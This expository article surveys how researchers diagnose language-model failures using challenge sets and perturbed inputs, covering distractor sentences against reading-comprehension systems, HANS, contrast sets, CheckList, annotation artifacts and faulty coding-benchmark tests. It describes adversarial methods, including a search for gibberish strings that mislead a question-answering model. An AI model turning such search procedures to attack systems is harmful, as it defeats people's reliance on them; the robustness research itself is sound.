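# Diagnosing training data and models from failures on challenge sets and perturbed inputs

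## What a failure on a changed input leaves unexplained

A machine-learning model can score well on a standard test and still fail when someone changes the questions slightly. Researchers make such changes on purpose and treat the failures as evidence of which skill the model lacks and why. The cause may be the training examples, the model's design, or the changed questions themselves. Many of the methods for telling these causes apart come from research on language.

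BiDAF, a program that answers questions about a passage of text, was given a Wikipedia paragraph about American football and the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" It correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean, even though the added sentence is about a different man, a different number and an invented game, and Elway is still the right answer.

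BiDAF may never have understood the paragraph, but that conclusion does not help anyone decide what to fix. If its training paragraphs seldom contained a decoy of this kind, training did little to teach it to reject one, and better examples might fix the problem. Better examples will not help if its design leaves it unable to compare two similar sentences closely.

### Training, testing and the two tasks

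A model of this kind learns from training data, a large collection of inputs with their correct answers. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until its outputs are close to those answers. Researchers then test the model on held-out data, examples kept out of training. They usually split the examples at random, so the training and held-out data follow the same distribution, meaning they contain the same kinds of example in about the same proportions. A benchmark's own held-out data is its original test set.

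This arrangement catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that differs from the skill the task should require but works on most of the training data, and therefore on most of the test data too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, add that once a shortcut produces mostly correct outputs, training does little to make the model learn anything harder.

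Many models learn in two stages. Google first pretrained its language model BERT on a very large amount of text by having it fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning then continued the training on a much smaller dataset for one particular task. A gap in the evidence can arise at either stage.

Two tasks recur throughout this research. One is question answering on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had paid online workers write 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer is always a stretch of text from the accompanying passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapor that falls under gravity, and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". The researchers put 80% of the articles into the training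 set and split the rest evenly between a development set, for use while building a model, and a test set. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so a partly right answer earns partial credit.

The other task is natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus, SNLI. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph without the photograph, and each wrote three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as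 definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. SNLI has 570,152 such pairs, all but 20,000 of them for training. Four more workers judged each of about 57,000 pairs, and individual labels matched the majority label 89% of the time, so even an original test set contains some disputable answers.

Captions describe only visible scenes, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. One pair, labeled neutral, has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Both datasets are still used; *Lost in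 Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

MultiNLI also shows that some changes of distribution matter much more than others. Its training data covers only five of its ten genres, so researchers can test a model on both familiar and new genres. ESIM, a neural network that aligns the words of the two sentences, scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. When trained on MultiNLI alone, the same network scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below the 86.7% of a version trained on SNLI. The fact that test data differs from training data therefore explains rather little by itself.

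### One low score, three possible causes

A challenge set is a test set that targets a particular skill or suspected weakness, and on which models do worse than on the original benchmark. Researchers often build one by perturbation, a controlled change to each input. The change may preserve the correct answer, as the sentence about Jeff Dean does, or alter it in a known way. The basic measurement is the performance gap:

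performance gap = score on the original test set − score on the challenge set

When Jia and Liang added their sentences, F1 fell 45.8 points, from 80.0 to 34.2, for the version of BiDAF that answered "Jeff Dean". Both scores come from the same model, before it trained on any challenge data.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) distinguishes two explanations for a model doing worse on a challenge set than on the original test set, which can both hold at once. A dataset weakness is a gap or bias in the training data that leaves the model without the evidence it needs to learn a skill. A model weakness means that the model or its learning procedure cannot acquire the skill even from suitable examples. A third possible explanation is a challenge-set flaw, such as wrong labels or cues that give the answer away. These problems need different remedies, so collecting more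 data to fix a model weakness, or redesigning a model because of a faulty test, wastes effort.

The score alone does not distinguish these cases. HANS, the challenge set of McCoy and colleagues, contains pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Two of the models they trained on MultiNLI, BERT and an older network called Decomposable Attention, got almost none of these pairs right.

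Decomposable Attention and BERT both score near zero, but probably for different reasons. Decomposable Attention registers which words a sentence contains and ignores their order, so it cannot distinguish this pair from "The lawyer called the judge" followed by the same sentence again, where the correct label is entailment. No amount of training data can change that. BERT does register word order. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires some grasp of which noun is the subject. They infer that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge and that training on MultiNLI had not taught it how to apply that knowledge to inference. The argument is indirect, but it makes a weakness in the dataset the more likely explanation for BERT's failure, whereas Decomposable Attention is limited by its design.

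A faulty or overly hard test could produce a low score as well. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, whereas an earlier study had found 92% for the same population on MultiNLI. But the workers erred about equally often whether the right answer was entailment or not, and the models failed almost exclusively where it was not. Difficulty alone would hardly produce so lopsided a pattern. (HANS also merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, so blind guessing earns 50% there and about 33% on MultiNLI. A performance gap between the two mixes those scales.)

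Sometimes all three causes are present. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) built a test of numerical reasoning. One example pairs the premise "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" with the hypothesis that Tim has less than 750 pounds. Six models scored between 21% and 31% on the test, worse than guessing.

The training data probably contributed. Quantities are scarce in MultiNLI, judging by its development set, and its crowdworkers often used "more than" or "less than" when they had to write a false sentence, so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever those phrases appear. The models may also lack the skill, since Naik and colleagues concluded from the errors that they rely on overlapping words and do no quantitative reasoning. At least two of three annotators agreed with the test's automatic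 labels on 91 of 100 sampled pairs, and nine doubtful labels in a hundred cannot account for a score of 21%. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules are enough to score above 80% on the test, so a high score would be poor evidence of arithmetic. The patterns behind those rules do not help a model that has not learned them, so a model can still score low.

### Diagnosis, attack and ranking

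People change inputs for other reasons than diagnosis. An attacker wants a wrong output and needs no explanation of it. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give the usual formal statement. For a model f and an input x to which it assigns the label l, the attacker looks for the closest input x′ that receives a different label:

minimize ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′, l′ ≠ l

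An attacker needs only one input that makes a model fail. For a system with real opponents, such as a spam filter, that failure matters whatever its cause. Jia and Liang treat robustness to attack as a separate goal from their own, which was to evaluate language understanding. Their most damaging procedure searched for ten-word strings, mostly gibberish, that would mislead a given model, and it reduced average F1 across four models to 6.7. This is a very effective attack, but a string of gibberish does not correspond to any particular skill that a model might lack. A diagnosis needs many failures that share a known property, and some reason to think that the property caused them.

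On the ordinary MultiNLI development data, the best of the six models that Naik and colleagues tested scored 74.2%, and a simple baseline scored 70.2%. When the researchers appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which changes no correct answer, the best model fell to 39.5% and the baseline to 51.4%. The scores are enough to show that the ranking reversed, which matters to anyone choosing between the two, but they don't explain why the best model was so fragile or why even the baseline lost almost 19 points. They also don't settle how much such a result should count against a model. Belinkov and Glass observe that whether a system should do well on specially chosen cases, as opposed to average ones, may depend on one's goals.

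### Similar drops, different verdicts

Machine translation researchers were already using challenge sets in the 1990s, when they were called test suites. Belinkov and Glass describe a lull of a couple of decades after that, and speculate that large-scale statistical evaluation had displaced challenge sets. Interest returned as neural models approached human scores on the new benchmarks. By 2017 the best system on SQuAD had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people, but Jia and Liang thought it unlikely that any existing system understood language nearly as well as people do.

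*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) reported that adding distracting sentences to passages lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. It attributed the drop to overstability, meaning that the models could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined the same failures in a later model by measuring how much each word of the question contributed to the answer. An added sentence could mislead the model when it changed an important question word to which the model had given little or no weight. This describes the model's fault more precisely but does not explain how it arose. Training data in which ignoring the word seldom led to an error would produce the same behavior.

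In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) replaced single words in SNLI premises, changing a man holding a saxophone, for example, to a man holding an electric guitar. People found the new pairs easier than the original test, but three models trained on SNLI lost between 22 and 33 points. The researchers concluded that such systems have limited ability to generalize.

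Glockner and colleagues' own breakdown, however, suggests that ESIM could learn the distinctions its training data supplied. The model was right on 40.2% of pairs whose swapped words had never appeared in a matching contradiction example during training, on 91.4% when there had been five to nine such examples, and on 98.5% when there had been a hundred or more. This is not a controlled experiment, since common words may be easier for other reasons too. Glockner and colleagues acknowledged that the model could learn from explicit examples, but replied that such examples are a very inefficient way to acquire simple facts about words. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a model should be expected to learn from limited data before its failures are blamed on the data.

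Naik and colleagues argued that people ignore an irrelevant phrase such as "and false is not true" without practice, and that a model should not have to train on the specific distraction either. McCoy and colleagues asked whether the model or the training data was at fault, and found evidence for both. A network that received the grammatical structure of each sentence did markedly better on some parts of HANS than two others with the same training data, so the model's design mattered. But the evidence from BERT persuaded them that too little signal in MultiNLI was also a large part of the problem.

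Liu and colleagues proposed an experiment to decide such cases. In their method, inoculation by fine-tuning, researchers fine-tune the failing model on a few examples from the challenge set and measure how much of the performance gap remains. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) presents this as a way to tell whether a low score comes from missing training examples or from the model's inherent inability to capture the phenomenon.

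## How challenge sets and perturbations are built and checked

Researchers learn little from fine-tuning a model on a few challenge examples if the examples are faulty. The model may improve only by picking up an unintended cue, and wrong labels may keep it from improving. How a challenge set is built also limits what researchers can conclude from a failure on it, even before any fine-tuning.

### One pair, six edits

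The premise "The chef handed the waiter a heavy tray" entails the hypothesis "The chef handed the waiter a tray". Two simple shortcuts would both label this pair correctly. The overlap rule predicts "entailment" if at least three quarters of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. The negation rule predicts "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not", and "entailment" otherwise. The table shows what each rule predicts when someone edits only the hypothesis.

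| Edited hypothesis | Correct label | Overlap rule | Negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef handed the watier a tray | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| The chef handed the waiter a tray and true is true | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| The chef handed the waiter a tray and false is not true | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| The chef handed the waiter a light tray | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
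| The waiter handed the chef a tray | neutral | entailment | entailment |
| The chef did not hand the waiter a tray | contradiction | neutral | contradiction |

The misspelling exposes neither rule, and the negation rule gets the last row right without understanding the sentence. An edit exposes a shortcut only when the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the edited sentence. Adding "and false is not true" exposes both rules, but each gives a different wrong answer, so the type of error can indicate which rule a model is using when the score alone can't.

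### Edits that keep the correct answer

Naik and colleagues took the sentence-encoding model that did best on MultiNLI, sampled 100 of its errors on genres seen in training and 100 on new genres, and sorted them by apparent cause. In the familiar genres, they attributed 29% of the errors to word overlap and 13% to negation words, and found no obvious cause for 26%. They then wrote rules to generate thousands of examples for six of the problems.

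Three of these stress tests add a statement that is always true to the premise or the hypothesis. Such a statement adds no information, so it cannot change whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. A spelling test swaps two neighboring letters in a word or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

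When a model fails on such an edit, its output depends on something that should make no difference, but it is harder to tell which part of the edit caused the failure. The negation test was meant to catch models that treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, yet Naik and colleagues found no increase in wrong "contradiction" answers. The extra errors were wrong "neutral" answers, as the overlap rule would produce. The word-overlap test works as a control because its added phrase contains no "not". The simple baseline lost almost 19 points on the negation test and 13 on the word-overlap test, so most of the negation-test loss probably has nothing to do with negation.

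The choice of tests also affects comparisons between models. The model whose errors were used to define the test categories scored highest on ordinary MultiNLI data but came last of six on four of the stress tests. It may be more fragile than the other models, but it might have done better on tests based on another model's errors.

Jia and Liang made their distracting sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
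2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar, and three more throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

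In the simplest version, called AddOneSent, a program adds one of the approved sentences at random. The F1 of the BiDAF ensemble, which answered "Jeff Dean", dropped from 80.0 to 46.9. This kind of failure is a sign of overstability.

### Edits that change the correct answer

A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the answer ought to change. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) tested for this across ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They made small edits to examples from each test set, usually changing the correct label. In one dataset, a model has to work out the order of two events, and replacing "once she was picked" with "before she was picked" reverses the order.

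Formally, a contrast set for an input x is a sample of inputs x′ that lie within some small distance of x, together with their correct labels y′:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, usually with y′ ≠ y

Nobody has a good distance measure for the meaning of sentences, so experts decide what counts as a small edit. The edit has to be small so that it leaves most of the original's misleading cues in place. A model that depends on those cues will then repeat its old answer, which the edit has made wrong.

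The people who wrote the edits were researchers who knew the datasets well, and in most cases they had created them. An edit usually took one to three minutes, though sentences that needed a full grammatical analysis took about fifteen. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic over a passage, a strong model's F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2. On film reviews, BERT fell only from 93.8% to 84.2%. (Other researchers have used similar edits as training data.)

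A low score shows that the model draws the line between labels in the wrong place near these examples. Because no one can write every possible edit, a high score doesn't rule out such errors. Gardner and colleagues call this "solely negative predictive power" and point out that ordinary test sets share it.

### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy counts examples one at a time. Consistency counts linked groups, and a group only counts if the model gets every example in it right:

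consistency = groups with every answer correct ÷ all groups

The following invented results cover four groups, each with an original example and two edits.

| Group | Model A (original, edit 1, edit 2) | Model B (original, edit 1, edit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, right | right, right, wrong |
| 2 | right, right, right | right, wrong, right |
| 3 | right, wrong, wrong | right, right, wrong |
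| 4 | right, wrong, wrong | right, wrong, right |

Both models get 8 of 12 examples right, an accuracy of 67%. They tie on the originals (4 of 4) and on the edits (4 of 8). But Model A gets every example right in two of the four groups, a consistency of 50%, while Model B does so in none. Model A seems to handle what groups 1 and 2 test, but Model B cannot be relied on for any of the four groups.

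Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, on whether a phrase belongs with the noun or the verb before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase goes with "ate", and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it goes with "spaghetti". The parser scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited versions, with one edit per original. If success on one were independent of success on the other, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). Its consistency, the share of pairs where it got both right, was 17.3%, not far above the 10.7% minimum those scores allow. It was mostly giving the same answer to both sentences. Gardner and colleagues also thought the parser had a fixed preference for one of the two words and largely ignored the phrase that followed.

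Consistency scores are hard to compare between datasets, since a model has more chances to make a mistake on a group of five examples than on a group of two.

### Templates and behavioral tests

Editing existing examples ties the tester to whatever the benchmark happens to contain. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an alternative from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without looking inside it. Their tool, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and the columns are three types of test. Google's commercial system for judging whether a text is positive or negative did badly on all three:

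- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple examples with known answers. The tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", lists some words for each slot, and the tool generates every combination. Google's system failed 76.4% of these.
- **Invariance tests** change real text in a way that should not matter, such as replacing one place name with another. Google's output changed in 20.8% of cases.
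- **Directional expectation tests** make a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make it more positive, but after negative additions of this sort Google's score rose noticeably 34.6% of the time.

The last two types need no labels, because they compare a model's outputs with each other.

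Templates can isolate an ability that ordinary test data mixes with others. BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the held-out reviews that contained negation, but it failed on 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Real reviews usually contain other signs of the writer's opinion, which this sentence almost entirely lacks.

The meaning of a failure depends on the answer the tester expected. BERT failed 94.6% of a set of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Its training data had no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues had to count middling probabilities as neutral. These failures reflect a gap in the training labels and reveal little about whether BERT understands the word "Australian".

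Passing can be even less informative, because a model that gives the same output for every input passes every invariance test. The commercial systems correctly treated "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

The grid seems to help people find problems. In a two-hour trial with 18 participants, those who had the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

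### Examples found by searching against a model

Testers can also use the model to choose the examples. *Beyond Leaderboards* classes data made to fool a particular model as adversarial evaluation, separate from stress tests. Jia and Liang's main procedure, AddSent, tries up to five approved sentences on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The BiDAF ensemble lost 46 points with the worst sentence and 33 with a randomly chosen one, so roughly 13 points of the drop came from picking the worst case.

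AddAny is the search that produces gibberish. It starts with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that lowers the model's expected score most. It needs the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, which many commercial systems don't reveal.

Gibberish that AddAny found by searching against the BiDAF ensemble reduced the ensemble's F1 to 2.7, but two versions of Match-LSTM still scored 48.8 and 51.1 on the same strings. Grammatical sentences chosen against the BiDAF ensemble did nearly as much damage to Match-LSTM as to BiDAF, with the two Match-LSTM versions scoring 32.7 and 34.2. Those sentences must exploit some fault that the models share, whereas much of what AddAny finds is specific to its target.

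For this reason, Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing process. They allow briefly checking a model's answers to a few trial edits to see which phenomena deserve attention, but they think watching its outputs while writing would bias the examples toward that model's quirks.

### Wrong labels and added difficulty

An automatic edit sometimes changes the answer when it shouldn't, or fails to change it when it should. Naik and colleagues' antonym test replaces a word in a sentence with its opposite and assumes that the new sentence contradicts the original. One of their counterexamples is a transcribed remark that ends in "yes". Changing "yes" to "no" doesn't create a contradiction, because the speaker said the word only out of habit. When three annotators relabeled 100 of these pairs, at least two agreed with the automatic label on 86.

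Fresh relabeling of this kind gives a rough ceiling for a model's score, here about 86%. The six models scored only 6% to 36% on the familiar genres.

Relabeling the examples that a model got wrong also helps, since faulty labels tend to be more common among them. Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found just one in which the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question. In that case, the procedure had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning.

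A perturbed test can be harder for people too, even when its labels are correct. The usual check is to give people the original and perturbed versions and compare their drop in score with the model's. Crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original SQuAD questions, 89.2 with a random distracting sentence and 79.5 under AddSent. AddSent exaggerates the drop for people because it keeps the worst result from up to five attempts, and people who answer five versions of a question will occasionally slip on one. Only 27.3% of their mistakes came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% of the models' mistakes. The random version is therefore the fairer comparison. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the BiDAF ensemble lost 33.

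Contrast sets do fairly well on the same check. People's accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the film reviews and by 1.2 on a dataset of arguments for and against a claim. On Quoref, which asks who or what a phrase refers to, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions may explain some of the model's drop. The people tested were the researchers themselves, though none answered questions they had written, and ordinary readers' accuracy might have fallen further.

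Perturbations can also produce odd wording, such as a sentence that ends with "and true is true" repeated five times. Annotators still agreed with 85% of the labels on those pairs, close to the usual rate for MultiNLI, so the wording does not seem to confuse people much. But it may confuse a model that has never seen anything like it, and the model would then fail for a reason unrelated to length.

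### Cues that give the answer away

The faults above make a test too hard, but others make it too easy. Liu and colleagues point out that every pair in the antonym test has the label "contradiction", so a program that always gives that answer would score 100%. To find less obvious giveaways, testers can use a partial-input baseline, in which they hide a part of the input that the task is supposed to require and check whether a model can still find the answer.

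*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried this on tests for models that match images with captions. Each test item shows a picture with a correct caption and a slightly different wrong one, and the model has to choose between them. In earlier challenge sets, a program wrote the wrong captions by replacing or shuffling words, which produced lines such as "The grass is eating the horse." Hsieh and colleagues gave the captions to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. Without seeing the images, these models beat 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used image-text model, on nine of ten tasks.

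Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement. ChatGPT wrote fluent and sensible wrong captions, and people removed any that happened to describe the picture correctly. For each remaining pair they calculated a gap for both text-only models:

g = score of the correct caption − score of the wrong caption

They discarded examples until each combination of plausibility and grammar gaps between the two captions was as common as its reverse, so that the more plausible or more grammatical caption was equally likely to be right or wrong. The text-only models then scored between 49% and 50%, which is chance, while people scored between 97% and 100%. The chance scores follow from how the examples were selected, so a text-only model not used in the selection would better test whether other cues remain.

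The old cues had also made one training method, which fine-tunes CLIP to reject wrong captions, look better than it was. When the wrong captions had one word replaced, the method raised accuracy on an old-style test from 77.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.5%, about as good as people. On the matching part of SugarCrepe, it raised accuracy from 84.8% to 88.3%, while people score 98.7%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the training had mostly taught the model to spot badly written captions. Any diagnosis by fine-tuning faces the same serious risk, because a model can improve on a flawed challenge set by learning to exploit its flaws.

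### Tests that reject correct answers

In programming tasks, the label is a program that tests the model's answer. SWE-bench gives a model a reported problem from a public software project and asks for a fix, then runs hidden tests to check whether the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that many of these tests were too specific and could reject correct solutions. The company had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

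That review missed many faults. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem did not specify. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

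The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, not to the other 362, which o3 could usually solve. It represents 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. But those 82 matter a lot for diagnosis, because they make up more than half of the failures that someone might otherwise have blamed on the model.

Some successes were suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had this option, so the model had probably seen the answer in training.

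An audit of failures rarely finds tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement, looked for both kinds of fault. An automatic filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks. Five engineers then judged each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They considered 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate it had reported on the same tasks was 80.3%,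 so if the estimate is right, at least about a tenth of all the tasks were broken but still passed.

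## Linking a pattern of failure to cues in the training data

After ruling out faults in a challenge set, a tester can look at which examples a model gets wrong and guess what shortcut it uses. If the guess is right, the shortcut should usually give the right answer in the training data, and the model should succeed where the shortcut gives the right answer and fail where it gives the wrong one. Testers can check both predictions with HANS, the challenge set with the judge and the lawyer.

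### Three shortcuts that usually work

McCoy and colleagues suspected that NLI models rely on three shortcuts, each of which predicts "entailment" from the form of the two sentences:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
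- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs to which each applies.

| Shortcut | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
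| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 counterexamples are fewer than one in a thousand of the 392,702 training pairs, and 133 of them are weak evidence against the shortcut because only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can get these 133 right by learning a second shortcut, which predicts "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, and keep using the first shortcut everywhere else.

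These counts show that the shortcuts would help a model during training, but not that any model learned them, so McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for this. For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. A model that uses the shortcut will answer "entailment" every time, so it will score near 100% on half of the pairs and near 0% on the other half. A model that is just unreliable should make mistakes on both halves.

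They also tried to rule out other explanations. The pairs that test a broad shortcut never fit a narrower one, so the hypothesis in a lexical-overlap pair is never an unbroken run of the premise's words. Every noun makes sense with every verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd. When an example depends on a verb's grammar, that verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each grammatical pattern the example needs.

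| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

SPINN is the network that receives each sentence's grammatical structure. All four models come close to the predicted pattern, but BERT doesn't always follow the shortcuts. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

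The labels seem sound, since three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. The crowdworkers' 76% excludes 105 people who got at least one easy control question wrong. Some of the sentences are known to mislead people. In an earlier experiment, some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

### Guessing the label from half the input

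McCoy and colleagues had to think of the shortcuts before they could test for them. Other researchers start with the training data and look for anything that predicts the label too easily.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This partial-input baseline scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI examples from genres seen in training, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets, and they clearly beat the most common label on six.

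To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is zero when a word occurs with a label as often as chance would predict, and it rises as the two occur together more often. Suppose a dataset has 300,000 hypotheses, a third of them with each label, and a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of which are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 0.003, p(word) is 0.0033 and p(label) is 0.333. The ratio is 2.7, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.99.

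A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, so a plain ranking would put it above the first word. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which lowers the first word's PMI to 0.84 and the second word's to 0.01.

In SNLI, the words with high PMI for contradiction include "nobody", "never" and "sleeping". Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a caption. "Cat" is also common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Words for broad categories, such as "animal" and "outdoors", indicate entailment, and neutral hypotheses often add a cause or purpose. The dog example in SNLI's instructions contained these last two patterns ("animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues think it primed the workers to write similar hypotheses.

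Other datasets also suggest that the cues come from how people write the examples. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words with the highest PMI in the data from lay annotators were all negation words, compared with only one of the top three in the data from experts. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that negation words are correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. A model that learns this cue from SNLI may therefore do worse on ordinary text. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model also learned the cue, with "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its main signs of contradiction.

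One of the statistics is directly relevant to HANS. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. With equal numbers of each label, a model that answered "entailment" for every hypothesis that used only words from its premise would be right about 96% of the time. Most HANS hypotheses are short, and entailed hypotheses in SNLI also tend to be short, so a model that used length as a cue would lean toward "entailment" on HANS too. But only about half of SNLI's shortest hypotheses are entailments, so length alone is unlikely to explain scores near zero.

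Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models use these cues by splitting each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy part of SNLI and 71.3% on the hard part. On MultiNLI it scored 86.2% and 59.3%, respectively. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

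The size of that drop is difficult to interpret. ESIM's 71.3% is still about twice chance accuracy, so the model must learn something from comparing the two sentences. The hard examples are also biased. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves that word mostly in examples with the other two labels. A model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction will do worse on the hard examples than one that ignores the word, so the hard score doesn't measure how well a model would do on data without cues.

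### Weak cues in common words

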